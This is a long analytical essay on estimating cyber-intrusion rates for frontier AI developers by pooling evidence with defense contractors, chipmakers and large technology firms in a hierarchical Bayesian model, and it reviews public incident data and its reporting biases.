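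Lindley and Smith also report a test by Melvin Novick and colleagues, who used 1968 records from 22 colleges to predict students' 1969 grades from four test scores. With a random quarter of the records, separate equations for each college had a mean squared error of 0.621, while equations that borrowed information across colleges had 0.560. The separate equations needed all the records to do as well. But Lindley and Smith warn that the method cannot be expected to work where exchangeability is an unreasonable assumption.

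### What it does not require

Exchangeable rates need not be equal. *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates* (Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh, 1986) analyzes air conditioning failures on 13 Boeing 720 aircraft. Someone who knows the aircraft only by number has no reason to expect more failures on one than on another, so the failure rates are exchangeable to that person. Yet the observed rates differ by a factor of five, and a test rejects equal true rates at about the 2% level. Likewise, an analyst may be convinced that intrusion rates vary widely across sectors and still treat them as exchangeable, provided she cannot say beforehand which sectors have higher rates.

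The firms need not be similar either. Differences between a missile maker and a chip plant break exchangeability only if they give a reason to expect more intrusions at one of them, or to expect some sectors' rates to be more closely linked than others. Medical researchers often use the word more loosely. In a basket trial, doctors give one drug to patients with different cancers that share a mutation. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2024), in *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing*, justify pooling by the expectation that these patients will respond similarly, and they call patients exchangeable if moving them between cancer groups would not change the estimated effect. Applied to firms, this would mean that moving a chipmaker into the defense group would not change the estimated intrusion rate, which is complete pooling. The hierarchical model needs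 only the weaker judgment that the sectors' rates are exchangeable.

Treating the sectors' intrusion rates as fully independent would defeat the purpose of pooling. Bernardo and Smith show that if someone regards quantities as fully independent, observing some of them cannot change that person's beliefs about the rest. Exchangeable rates are independent only once α and β are known. Because α and β are unknown, each sector's record carries information about the other sectors' rates.

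A judgment of exchangeability depends on what the analyst knows, so two analysts with different information can disagree about whether the same four rates are exchangeable without either being wrong. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, ask how far data can support such judgments and how far they must rest on "pure faith". For AI developers, the data can contribute little because their record is short.

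Some statisticians doubt that anyone holds such beliefs. In *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a discussion on a statistics blog, one participant calls exchangeability "unrealistic and unreasonable to believe in", though helpful for analysis. The objection is that it commits the analyst to ignoring the order of the observations, whatever pattern turns up. This applies to the firm-years within each sector. If all 12 defense intrusions had happened in the last two years, most analysts would suspect a rising rate, but a model with exchangeable firm-years would treat them the same as 12 intrusions spread evenly over the period. The objection is sound, and the practical response is to check for such patterns before using the totals.

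### Swapping the labels on four sectors

Two bets can help test whether an analyst's beliefs are exchangeable. One ticket pays $100 if the true rate is higher for defense contractors than for chipmakers, and the other pays $100 if it is lower. If her beliefs are exchangeable, she would pay the same for both tickets, and the same would hold for each of the other five pairs of sectors. If she would pay more for one ticket, the sector labels carry information that the model ignores. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for exchangeability, because the shared-supplier example passes it without being exchangeable.

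An analyst who sees only rows marked A to D would naturally be indifferent between them. Indifference is harder to maintain once the sectors are named, and a single fact can end it. If a law requires defense contractors to report every intrusion to an authority, while firms in the other sectors may keep quiet, the law raises the defense contractors' rate of known intrusions even if attackers get into all four sectors equally often. The analyst would then pay more for the ticket on defense than for the tickets on the other sectors.

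Lindley and Smith give similar examples from field trials. The yields of different crop varieties might be exchangeable, but not if some varieties are controls and the rest experimental, or if the researcher already knows the order of the treatments' effects. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, face this problem when they study how well an early sign of benefit predicts survival in each class of drugs for advanced colorectal cancer. Doctors give one class only to patients without certain mutations, so the early sign may predict survival differently for that class, and pooling all the classes risks what Papanikos and colleagues call "excessive shrinkage".

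Hiding the labels restores the symmetry, but a model with a common distribution can still predict badly. *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, a solution to a textbook exercise, concerns the divorce rates of eight American states, including Nevada. The reader does not learn which rate belongs to which state, so the eight rates are exchangeable. But Nevada was long known for quick divorces, and a reader who knows this expects one very high rate. If the first seven rates are all moderate, the eighth is probably Nevada's, and the reader should expect it to be high. A model with a common distribution would instead predict another moderate rate.

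The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the series could be extended indefinitely with the same symmetry. Bernardo and Smith construct the simplest exception from three quantities, two equal to 1 and one equal to 0, with each of the three arrangements equally probable. Swapping the labels leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but if one quantity is 0 the other two must be 1, and the correlation between any two is −1/2. Draws from a common unknown distribution can never be negatively correlated, and Bernardo and Smith prove that no fourth quantity can be added to these three without breaking the symmetry.

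An analyst pooling four sectors must therefore be able to imagine adding others, such as banks, hospitals and airlines, and being equally ignorant about each. If she has heard that one unnamed sector among the four accounts for nearly all break-ins, low rates in three sectors should raise her estimate for the fourth, but the shrinkage formula would lower it.

### Ten pumps at a nuclear plant

The classic data for this kind of model come from pumps in ten systems at the Farley 1 nuclear plant. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh list the failures and running times in a report that became a journal article in 1987. The operating modes in the table come from *The NLMIXED Procedure*, SAS documentation that reanalyzes the data.

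| Pump | Operation | Failures | Running time (thousand hours) | Failures per thousand hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continuous | 5 | 94.320 | 0.053 |
| 2 | Intermittent | 1 | 15.720 | 0.064 |
| 3 | Continuous | 5 | 62.880 | 0.080 |
| 4 | Continuous | 14 | 125.760 | 0.111 |
| 5 | Intermittent | 3 | 5.240 | 0.573 |
| 6 | Continuous | 19 | 31.440 | 0.604 |
| 7 | Intermittent | 1 | 1.048 | 0.954 |
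| 8 | Intermittent | 1 | 1.048 | 0.954 |
| 9 | Intermittent | 4 | 2.096 | 1.908 |
| 10 | Intermittent | 22 | 10.480 | 2.099 |

The structure is the same as for intrusions, with pumps as groups, failures as events and running time as exposure. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh first treated all ten rates as draws from one distribution. The estimated spread was so large that data from the other pumps barely changed the estimates for pumps with short records. They then found that the four pumps with the longest records all ran continuously, while the other six ran intermittently or were on standby. They concluded that the six had "consistently higher failure rates".

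Overall, the continuous pumps failed less often, with 43 failures in 314,400 hours (0.14 per thousand hours), compared with 32 in 35,632 hours (0.90 per thousand) for the others. But "consistently" is too strong, because pump 2 ran intermittently and had the second-lowest rate of all, and pump 6 ran continuously and had a higher rate than pumps 2 and 5.

When Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh fitted the two groups separately, the estimation methods agreed much better, and the confidence regions for the two groups' distributions shrank and only partly overlapped. They call the assumption of a common population a "pleasant fiction" to start from, and suggest explaining some of the spread by classification or regression. Gaver, Jacobs and O'Muircheartaigh (1990) later studied predictions from Poisson regression models of this kind in *Regression analysis of hierarchical poisson-like event rate data*.

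*Pumps*, an example for the Bayesian software BUGS that follows a 1993 analysis by George and colleagues, gives all ten rates one gamma distribution and does not separate the pumps by operating mode. The copy of the data described in R Documentation's *Pump reliability data set from Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh (1987)* has a column for operating mode. Using one distribution is defensible for someone who has only the counts and times, but it discards relevant information if they also know how the pumps operate.

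Whether to pool all ten pumps or separate them by operating mode matters most for a pump with little history. Fitting a gamma distribution to all ten by maximum marginal likelihood gives α = 0.82 and β = 1.26 thousand hours, with a mean of 0.65 failures per thousand hours. Fitting each mode separately gives means of about 0.20 for continuous pumps and 1.07 for the rest. A new pump that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an estimated rate of 0.36 if the distribution is fitted to all ten pumps, 0.17 if it is fitted only to the continuous ones, and 0.59 if it is fitted only to the others. However, the separate fits use only four and six pumps, and rates still vary widely within each mode, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 times the mean, compared with 1.1 times for all ten.

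### Exchangeable after adjustment

Splitting the pumps by mode assumes exchangeability within each group and not between them. A more general approach is *conditional exchangeability*, in which the analyst adjusts for known differences and assumes symmetry only for what remains. For intrusion rates the usual form is

log λ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

Each x is a *covariate*, a known feature of the sector such as whether the law requires it to report intrusions, and each b measures how strongly that feature affects the rate. The group effect u is the sector's remaining difference from what its covariates predict. Only the u values need to be exchangeable. Using the logarithm keeps the rate positive and means that each effect multiplies the rate.

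The worked example, whose counts are invented, can include the reporting law. Suppose that defense contractors report every intrusion and that only half of the intrusions in the other sectors come to light. The covariate x is 1 for defense and 0 elsewhere, and b₁ is log 2, or 0.69. Adjusted to the other sectors' level of reporting, the defense contractors' rate is 0.06 instead of 0.12. The mean of the three long records falls from 0.12 to 0.10, and repeating the earlier calculation of the spread gives a β of about 25 instead of 50. The AI developers' rate falls from 0.10 to 0.078, and their annual compromise probability falls from 9.5% to 7.4%. The drop comes partly from the lower mean and partly from the wider spread, which gives their own good record more weight.

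This works because b₁ came from outside the data. The analyst could not estimate it from the four sectors, because only one of them has the reporting duty. The defense contractors' count fits a law that doubles the known rate in an unusually secure sector, but it also fits a law that has no effect in an average one. If b₁ were completely free, the defense record would be used entirely to estimate the law's effect, leaving two sectors to estimate the mean and spread for AI developers. Matching the mean and variance of those two gives β = 20 and a rate of 0.085 for AI developers, based on even weaker evidence than before.

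With a second covariate, b₀, b₁ and b₂ are all free, and the equation can usually fit the three long records exactly, whatever the covariates are. The estimated leftover spread is then zero, and a method that accepts this estimate gives the AI developers exactly the rate the equation predicts, with no weight on their own record. The result looks precise because no data are left to test the equation. Even a single covariate leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the spread among the three records, so an ordinary 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors to each side, compared with about 2 when there are many groups.

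The same problem appears in the pump data, which have ten groups. SAS fits a model by Draper that predicts failure counts, not rates. Each operating mode has its own intercept and its own slope for running time, and a fifth parameter describes the remaining spread. At a running time of about 11,700 hours, the model predicts 3.2 times as many failures for a continuous pump as for an intermittent one, the reverse of what the raw totals suggest. The 95% limits on that ratio run from one-ninth to 92. No continuous pump had run for less than 31,000 hours, so the comparison also extrapolates far beyond the data. These limits are probably too narrow, since SAS notes that its standard errors are roughly half the uncertainty in Draper's Bayesian analysis, most likely because its method treats the estimated spread as exact.

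If headcount or revenue affects the intrusion rate, an analyst can estimate the effect from a hundred defense contractors of different sizes and apply it to AI developers within the same range of sizes. This does not work for a feature that every firm in a sector shares, such as a legal duty to report, because a thousand more defense contractors would all have the same duty. Estimating that effect requires more sectors, a sector in which the rule changed partway through the record, or outside evidence on how many intrusions go unreported.

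## What has been counted in defense, semiconductor and technology firms

In 2013 a US Senate committee compared the intrusions known to defense contractors and investigators with those known to the military command that depended on the contractors. The command knew of one in ten. Most other public figures for the three comparison sectors are lists of victims, without a count of the firms that could have been victims.

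### Defense contractors

The US Transportation Command moves troops and equipment largely on private companies' aircraft and ships. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2014 *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* found about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events at these companies between June 2012 and May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat", the US government's term for a sophisticated attacker that usually works for a state. Investigators attributed all 20 to China. According to the committee's press release, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, a survey of a few contractors found 11 of the 20 and the FBI or the Defense Department knew of the other nine, while the command knew of two of the 20.

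The committee surveyed 11 contractors (six airlines, three shipping companies and two firms that provide information technology for logistics) about intrusions in the first half of 2013. Eight knew of none. The other three reported 31 from that period and one from August, for individual totals of 24, 4 and 4. Of the 32 intrusions, 11 were state-linked.

Contracts required more than 80 companies to report intrusions to the command. The first two rates below use 80 as the number of firms at risk.

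| What is counted | Intrusions | Firms | Years | Intrusions per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked intrusions at all contractors | at least 20 | about 80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The ones the command knew of | 2 | about 80 | 1 | 0.025 |
| All intrusions at the surveyed contractors | 31 | 11 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| State-linked intrusions at the surveyed contractors | 10 or 11 | 11 | 0.5 | 1.8 to 2.0 |

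These rates differ by a factor of more than 200, although they all describe one command's contractors at about the same time. Part of the gap is due to who was asked. The FBI or a Defense Department office had files on nearly all 20 intrusions, but a count from the command's files alone would have found two.

The Poisson formula also fails here. At 5.6 intrusions per firm-year, the annual compromise probability would be 99.6%, and fewer than one of the 11 firms should have gone half a year without an intrusion. Eight of them did, as far as they knew. Counting firms instead of intrusions is safer. Three of 11 firms, or 27%, had at least one intrusion in half a year, with an exact 95% interval from 6% to 61%. The full-year figure would be 27% if attackers only ever got into the same three firms, and 47% if every firm had the same independent 27% chance in each half-year. For all 80 contractors,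 the lower limit is 7.5%, because the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, which collects reports from contractors, knew of successful intrusions at six of them during the committee's period.

The command's low count was largely due to the wording of its contracts. It began adding the reporting clause in 2010, and by August 2013 contractors had sent it two reports. The clause covered only intrusions that affected Defense Department information, and none of the contractors that discussed it with the committee interpreted it as the command intended. The firm with 24 intrusions had the clause in its contract only as an option, which the command had never exercised. Another firm believed the clause applied only to one subcontractor's network. It reported its four intrusions to a Defense Department sharing program, but four to nearly seven months after discovering them.

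It is also unclear how well these firms represent defense contractors. Most of the surveyed companies are commercial airlines and shippers, and the two technology firms had 28 of the 32 intrusions. A weapons maker may attract more attention from foreign intelligence services than a freight airline, but it may also defend itself better.

### A larger count with no denominator

Since 2015, a standard clause in defense contracts has required companies to report incidents affecting sensitive but unclassified defense information to the Cyber Crime Center within three days of discovery. *DOD Cybersecurity*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the center received over 1,500 of these reports between September 2015 and the end of 2021. From a sample, GAO estimated that 36% described a successful compromise and 9% a failed attempt, and that in the remaining 55% the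 company did not know the outcome.

That implies about 540 confirmed compromises, or nearly 1,370 if every unknown outcome was a compromise. The annual range is 86 to 216. Sampling error of up to eight percentage points widens the range slightly. Many outcomes are unknown because companies report before they finish investigating. Officials at the center told GAO that much of the information isn't available within three days. Companies filed about half of the reports more than four days after discovery, and a fifth more than 20 days after, but only 11% of reports had a follow-up.

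Companies also sent 4,371 voluntary reports over the same period. These describe activity below the threshold for a mandatory report, so adding them would mix intrusions with events that may have been only a suspicious email.

No one has published a matching count of firms. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the number of cleared contractors, those allowed to handle classified information, at more than 10,000. Dividing by 10,000 firms gives a rate of 0.009 per firm-year for confirmed compromises and 0.022 for the upper count. But the duty to report covers unclassified information, so it also applies to firms without a clearance, and the true denominator may be much larger and the rate lower. On the other hand, companies can only report the intrusions they notice and consider reportable, and the Senate inquiry gives little reason to think they report most of them.

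The public cannot follow this count from year to year. Redspin's *How Many DIB Cyber Incidents Go Unreported* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security assessments to contractors, says the government does not publish a running total of the reports. The center's annual report, DC3 (2025), gives totals for its threat-reporting products (1,296) and the technical indicators it shared (170,503), but not for incidents.

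So there are two defensible rates for defense contractors, about 0.25 from the Senate inquiry and about 0.01 from the mandatory reports. The worked example can show how much the choice matters, although its other counts remain invented. The defense contractors' 12 intrusions in 100 firm-years become 25 in one version and 1 in the other, and the rest of the calculation stays the same:

| Defense contractors' record | Common mean | β | AI developers' rate | Annual compromise probability |
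|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in 100 firm-years | 0.163 | 21 | 0.109 | 10.2% |
| 12 in 100 firm-years | 0.120 | 50 | 0.100 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 firm-years | 0.083 | 12 | 0.063 | 6.0% |

Both replacements widen the spread between sectors, which reduces borrowing. In the first row, the reduced borrowing offsets most of the effect of the higher common mean, so the AI developers' estimate hardly changes. In the last row, the lower mean and the wider spread both push the estimate down.

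Other well-known figures for defense can't be turned into rates. HSToday repeats a GAO example in which Chinese hackers breached five US defense and technology firms in late 2021, but doesn't say how many firms they tried. Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* quotes a list of security failures that includes Chinese hackers targeting more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stealing designs. A company can be targeted without being breached, so this figure doesn't count intrusions, and it doesn't count all the firms at risk either. In February 2022 the FBI and two other US agencies warned that Russian state hackers had regularly targeted cleared contractors for at least two years. The agencies described the attackers' methods but gave no total.

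### Chipmakers

The semiconductor record consists almost entirely of individual cases and campaigns. In 2020 CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, described a campaign that had reached at least seven Taiwanese chip firms over about two years. Calculating a rate also requires the number of chip firms where CyCraft would have known about an intrusion, and that number is missing. If it was 50, the rate is 0.07 per firm-year, and if it was 200, the rate is 0.0175. A security company sees mainly its own customers and the firms that call it in after an attack. Including the firms that call after an attack inflates the rate, because they are in the data as a result of being attacked.

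A 2025 report from Proofpoint, an American email security company, is even less useful for this purpose because the company counted phishing attempts rather than intrusions. The report describes campaigns that spring by three groups linked to the Chinese state against Taiwan's chip industry. Estimating intrusions from attempts would require a success rate, which victims of espionage rarely disclose.

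In 2023 the newspaper NRC reported that Chinese hackers had been inside the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP from late 2017 until early 2020. The rate λ counts the start of an intrusion, so this one known intrusion adds one event in 2017 and none afterwards, although it touched four calendar years. A board that wants to know whether someone is already inside needs the rate multiplied by the average length of an intrusion, which gives the expected number of intruders inside a firm at any moment. With the worked example's invented rate of 0.06 a year for chipmakers and an average stay of two and a quarter years, that number is 0.135. The chance of at least one intruder is then 12.6%, more than double the 5.8% chance that a new intrusion begins within a year.

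The public also learned about the NXP intrusion more than three years after it ended, so anyone who counted chipmakers' intrusions in 2021 would have missed it.

Chipmakers suffer ordinary crime as well. Ladish and Heim discuss the theft of data from the American chip designer Nvidia by a group called Lapsus$, and mention early hints that the attackers were teenagers. Lapsus$ also broke into Samsung, which makes chips, and Microsoft in the same few weeks of 2022. A tally by sector would count two intrusions at chipmakers and one at a technology firm. The hierarchical model would treat these as independent evidence about the two sectors, but one group carried out all three using similar methods, so the independence assumption can fail between sectors as well as within one.

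Incident data are less complete for chipmakers than for the other sectors because of where chipmakers are located. The best-known commercial database of cyber incidents comes from Advisen, an insurance data company now owned by Zywave. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) analyzed its 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, affecting 49,496 organizations. About 83% of the events happened in the United States, 3.2% in Asia and 2.7% in the European Union. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, so an intrusion rate for chipmakers estimated from this database would mostly describe American firms. Shevchenko and colleagues also think it safe to assume that the database misses a relatively high share of events, because companies are reluctant to report them.

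### Large technology firms

The famous cases at technology firms are easy to misuse. In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and targeted at least 20 other large companies, in a campaign later known as Aurora. Those companies included finance, media and chemical firms, and Google did not say how many of the attacks succeeded. The announcement therefore provides one confirmed intrusion for the technology sector, at Google.

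Microsoft disclosed three state intrusions in little more than three years. At the end of 2020 it said that the attackers behind the SolarWinds campaign, which spread through a software update, had viewed some of its source code. In July 2023 it said that a Chinese group had used a stolen signing key to read email at about two dozen organizations. In January 2024 it reported that a Russian state group had read the email of some of its senior executives. This is about one disclosure per firm-year, but it is not a valid rate for the sector if Microsoft was chosen because of its intrusions. A sector rate must also count the years of large technology firms that had no such disclosure in that period.

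Some intrusions at technology firms do not require state backing. Ladish and Heim cite the 2020 hijacking of Twitter, in which attackers, probably teenagers, manipulated a few employees, reached the company's internal tools and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. An analyst can include this event to estimate the chance of intrusion by anyone, or exclude it to estimate the chance of intrusion by a state. Either choice is legitimate if the analyst applies the same rule to every sector.

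Securities filings come closest to providing a proper denominator for an intrusion rate, because every listed company has to file reports whether or not it has had an intrusion. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies listed in the United States to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. *Cyentia's Cyber Risk Data & Methodology*, which describes the data behind the Cyentia Institute's research reports, mentions a tracker that combines such filings with breach notices to state authorities and news stories. The tracker covers over 12,000 companies and about 9,000 incidents. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need to know how long the tracker had followed each company.

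Whether an incident is "material" is a judgment about whether it matters to investors. Microsoft said in its filing on the Russian intrusion that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. It disclosed the intrusion anyway, but a less cautious company might not have. A very large firm can lose a lot of sensitive information before the loss affects its share price, so filings probably understate the intrusion rate most for the largest technology firms.

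### The Cyentia study and its denominator

The most thorough published model of incident frequency is in the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US government's cybersecurity agency sponsored. It covers 2008 to 2024 and uses the Zywave database, which now has over 150,000 incidents. Cyentia counts each organization's incidents in rolling 12-month windows and models the counts with a negative binomial distribution, using random effects to partially pool the estimates by industry and revenue.

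By this method, a typical firm had a 9.3% chance of at least one incident in the next year as of 2024, up from 2.5% in 2008. The figure was 11.2% in manufacturing and 8.4% in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies. The likelihood of an incident varied more with size than with industry. Organizations with revenue above $100 billion were 3.46 times as likely to have an incident as the median organization, and those with revenue below $10 million were 0.60 times as likely.

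Cyentia does not report defense, semiconductor or technology firms as separate groups. It uses the standard North American industry codes, which put chip factories and aircraft makers under manufacturing with food and furniture makers. Some defense contractors fall under professional services, and Apple and Amazon would not fall under information. A subsidiary's incident may also be recorded under its parent company. Cyentia suspects that this explains the very high incident frequency in a category that consists mainly of holding companies.

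The 9.3% depends heavily on which organizations are in the denominator. Nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, so Cyentia divides by the number in its incident database. The database leaves out organizations that have never had a publicly recorded incident, so the denominator is too small and the probability is too high. Cyentia calls the figure an upper bound and defends it as the cautious choice for risk management, arguing that the organizations likely to have a future incident have probably had one already.

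In the worked example, which uses invented counts, including only the AI developer that had an intrusion cuts the sector's exposure from 20 firm-years to four and raises its annual compromise probability from 4.9% to 22%.

In a long record the distortion depends on the true rate. If every firm in a sector has the same Poisson rate λ, the probability that a firm has at least one incident in 17 years, and so enters the database, is 1 − e^(−17λ). The rate among the firms that enter is then

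λ / (1 − e^(−17λ))

| True rate | Firms with at least one incident in 17 years | Rate among those firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16% | 0.064 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 0.087 |
| 0.20 | 97% | 0.207 |

The rate cannot fall below 1/17, or 0.059, because each firm in the denominator has had at least one incident. Likewise, if all of these firms had an incident between 2008 and 2024, at least 5.9% of them must have one in an average year. Cyentia's estimated probability rises from 2.5% through 6.1% to 9.3% over that period, so its average is close to this minimum. The level of the curve may therefore reflect the length of the database more than the risk to a typical firm. The rise since 2008 is better evidence about risk, although improved reporting could explain some of it.

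This denominator would also bias a hierarchical model's estimates. The true rates in the first two rows of the table differ by a factor of five, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only 1.4. The measured rates make the sectors look more alike than they are, so a model fitted to them would underestimate the between-sector spread and borrow too much information across sectors.

With that caveat, Cyentia's figures offer a rough check on the prior for the spread. The study charts the yearly probabilities of eight sectors, from 4.1% for entertainment to 11.2% for manufacturing. After conversion to rates, the standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.39. An appendix gives probabilities relative to the median for 20 sectors, and their spread on the same scale is 0.26. The worked example has a spread of 0.43, which gives the AI developers a rate of 0.100. With the common mean still at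 0.12, a spread of 0.39 would raise that rate to 0.102, and a spread of 0.26 would raise it to 0.111. The real spread is probably wider than either of Cyentia's figures because the denominator compresses the differences, and a wider spread would reduce the weight on the common mean. The figures also cover all kinds of incidents, and sectors may differ more in their rates of espionage than in their overall incident rates.

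The study ranks sectors differently in its charts and its appendix. Manufacturing has the highest current probability of the eight charted sectors, well ahead of information. In the appendix, information is higher, at 1.55 times the median sector, while manufacturing is at 1.03. This is probably because the appendix covers more years, and the probability for manufacturing was only about 2% fifteen years ago. The study also gives two figures for how far the probability for the largest companies has fallen since 2008, a half in one place and a third in another. An analyst who needs one number for chipmakers or technology firms would therefore get different answers from different parts of the study.

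### Other models of incident counts

Leslie and colleagues studied 41 organizations that were included because they used the same security provider, whether or not anyone had broken into them. Organizations with no intrusions therefore count in the denominator. The researchers describe the period only as several months long, so the counts cannot be turned into yearly rates.

The evidence for the negative binomial model is mixed. The version with a small allowance for extra variation handled the two largest counts best, but its improvement over the Poisson model was not statistically significant.

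In the version with the small allowance, research-oriented organizations had about 6.5 times as many intrusions as the rest, and educational institutions about 14 times as many, after adjusting for network traffic and other features. The 95% interval for educational institutions runs from 1.5 to about 130 times, because there were only two of them. The factor of 6.5 for research-oriented organizations is much larger than the factor of about 1.5 by which sectors typically differ from the middle in the worked example. Frontier AI developers, chip designers and defense laboratories all do a lot of research, and the study did not separate any of these.

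The number of computers on an organization's network was not a significant predictor in that model, although it was in the Poisson version, while Cyentia finds a strong effect of revenue. The two results are compatible because revenue may attract attackers and journalists in a way that the number of computers doesn't. Large companies' incidents are also more likely to become public, which affects Cyentia's data but not data from a provider that monitors the networks itself. Leslie and colleagues also caution that their computer count is an estimate that may cover only a fraction of the network.

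Researchers have also fitted Bayesian mixed models to breach notices collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American nonprofit. Such a model can predict the number of breaches for a type of organization in a region, treating each quarter of the year as a group and using data from the other quarters to inform each quarter's estimate. This is partial pooling over time, not across sectors. Because the prediction is a total for a whole category, estimating one firm's chance of a breach also requires the number of firms in that category.

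### Why the counts cannot be added together

Each of these sources records a different kind of event. The Senate committee separated state-linked intrusions from the rest, while the mandatory defense reports cover any incident that affects certain information. Leslie and colleagues counted confirmed malware. Breach notices concern personal data, because the laws that require them protect individuals from identity theft, so the theft of a missile or chip design may not require one. Cyentia's incidents include accidental disclosures, system failures, lost devices and attacks that only take a website offline.

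The raw Zywave data are broader still. One of the 16 event types that Shevchenko and colleagues describe, companies' use of personal information to contact people without permission, accounts for 1,916 of the 4,667 events with a recorded loss (41%). These events, such as unwanted marketing calls, have no bearing on whether someone will steal a company's most valuable files.

A fixed ratio is not a reliable way to convert one kind of count into another. In the Senate survey, 11 of 32 intrusions, or about a third, were state-linked, but that ratio comes from three firms, one of which had 24 of the intrusions. The ratio also surely varies by sector. A retailer holds card numbers that criminals can sell, while a maker of chip-design software holds little that they can sell quickly but much that a foreign government would want.

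Reporting rules also differ among the three sectors, so some sectors' intrusions are counted more completely than others. Defense contractors have a contractual duty to report, but the reports stay inside the government. Large technology firms are mostly listed companies, and they hold the personal data of millions of people, so breach-notice laws apply to many of their incidents. Chipmakers hold fewer consumer records, and many are based outside the United States, so their intrusions are the least likely of the three to enter an American database. Cyentia Institute attributes the high incident frequency of public bodies in its data to their stricter disclosure requirements. It also suspects that the number of public incidents stopped growing around 2013 partly because attackers had become more discreet. The sectors of most interest to states may therefore have the least complete records.

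A hierarchical model can allow for this if someone knows the share of intrusions that becomes known. Call the share q. If intrusions follow a Poisson distribution and each becomes known independently with probability q, then the known ones also follow a Poisson distribution, with mean q · λ · E over E firm-years. The effect is the same as shortening the record from E to qE, and the sector's estimated rate becomes

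(α + y) / (β + qE)

The Senate inquiry is one of the few sources that measure q directly. From the command's point of view, q was 2 in 20, or 0.1. There is no comparable measurement for chipmakers or technology firms.

The share q also depends on time, because intrusions surface late. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) notes that delays make recent years look safer than they were and follow different patterns in different industries. It finds the longest delays in finance among four American sectors, the others being education, health care and public administration, but does not cover defense, semiconductors or technology. Cyentia's database showed an apparent drop in incidents in the last quarter of 2024, which disappeared when the researchers substituted more than 3,500 incidents from a news-monitoring service.

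When intrusions take time to become known, a short record misses a larger share of them than a long one. Suppose that half of all intrusions become known at once and the other half exactly two years later, and that the worked example's three long records each cover ten firms over ten years. Those records then miss 10% of their intrusions, and the AI developers' four-year record misses 25%. The effective exposure falls from 100 firm-years to 90 for each long record and from 20 to 15 for the AI developers. Repeating the calculation with the same invented counts gives α = 6 and β = 45 for the three long records, and a rate of 7/60, or 0.117, for the AI developers. Their annual compromise probability rises from 9.5% to 10.9%.

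No published model appears to pool state intrusions across defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms. An analyst could start building one by choosing firms by a rule unrelated to intrusions, such as taking the 30 largest listed companies in each sector in 2015. She would search for intrusions at every firm, record firms with none as zeros, and date each intrusion by when it began. Ten years of data would give 300 firm-years per sector, three times the exposure in the worked example. This approach would still miss secret intrusions and leave out the small suppliers through which attackers often reach larger firms, but the intrusions and firm-years in each rate would come from the same set of firms.

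## Whether frontier AI developers are exchangeable with these firms

Pooling AI developers with defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms makes sense only if an analyst, before seeing the counts, has no reason to expect a higher or lower rate in any one of the four sectors. The argument that AI developers meet this condition has five premises:

1. The same intruders want what AI developers hold.
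2. AI developers defend themselves about as well as the other firms do.
3. Outsiders learn of about the same share of their intrusions.
4. Their intrusion rate is steady enough for past years to inform the next one.
5. They form a separate group, although Google, Microsoft and Meta are large technology firms as well as AI developers.

Exchangeability can hold even when one of the premises supporting it is false. Defenses can differ between sectors as long as nobody can tell in advance whose are weaker. Known differences can also offset each other, since weak defenses raise the rate of known intrusions and poor detection lowers it. The evidence is strongest on who the intruders are and weakest on whether the intrusion rate is steady.

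### The record at AI developers

Three security events at AI developers count as known intrusions. Most of the others that make news do not, because nobody broke into the developer's own systems. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public, and it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The other two intrusions, at OpenAI and Mistral, both came from the TanStack campaign of 2026.

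It is hard to say whether the TanStack campaign was crime or espionage. Planting malicious code in public software packages looks like the work of criminals, who don't much care whose computers they infect. But the security company CrowdStrike attributes a similar compromise of Axios, a package with about 100 million downloads a week, to hackers linked to North Korea, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). AI tools make crime and espionage even harder to tell apart. Investigators used to infer a state's involvement from an attack's sophistication, but Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes that signal as no longer reliable.

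The clearest state intrusion was at Microsoft, where a Russian group read senior executives' email. It belongs in the AI developers' record only if Microsoft counts as an AI developer.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the path stayed open for several weeks, but that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the core networks. The case is borderline because the contractors used models they had no right to use but did not enter Anthropic's networks, so whether it counts depends on how strictly an intrusion is defined.

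Intrusion counts usually exclude insider theft, because an employee who copies files he is allowed to open has not broken in. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with firms in China. The loss from insider theft may be as large as the loss from an intrusion, so a board worried about theft needs a separate estimate for insiders.

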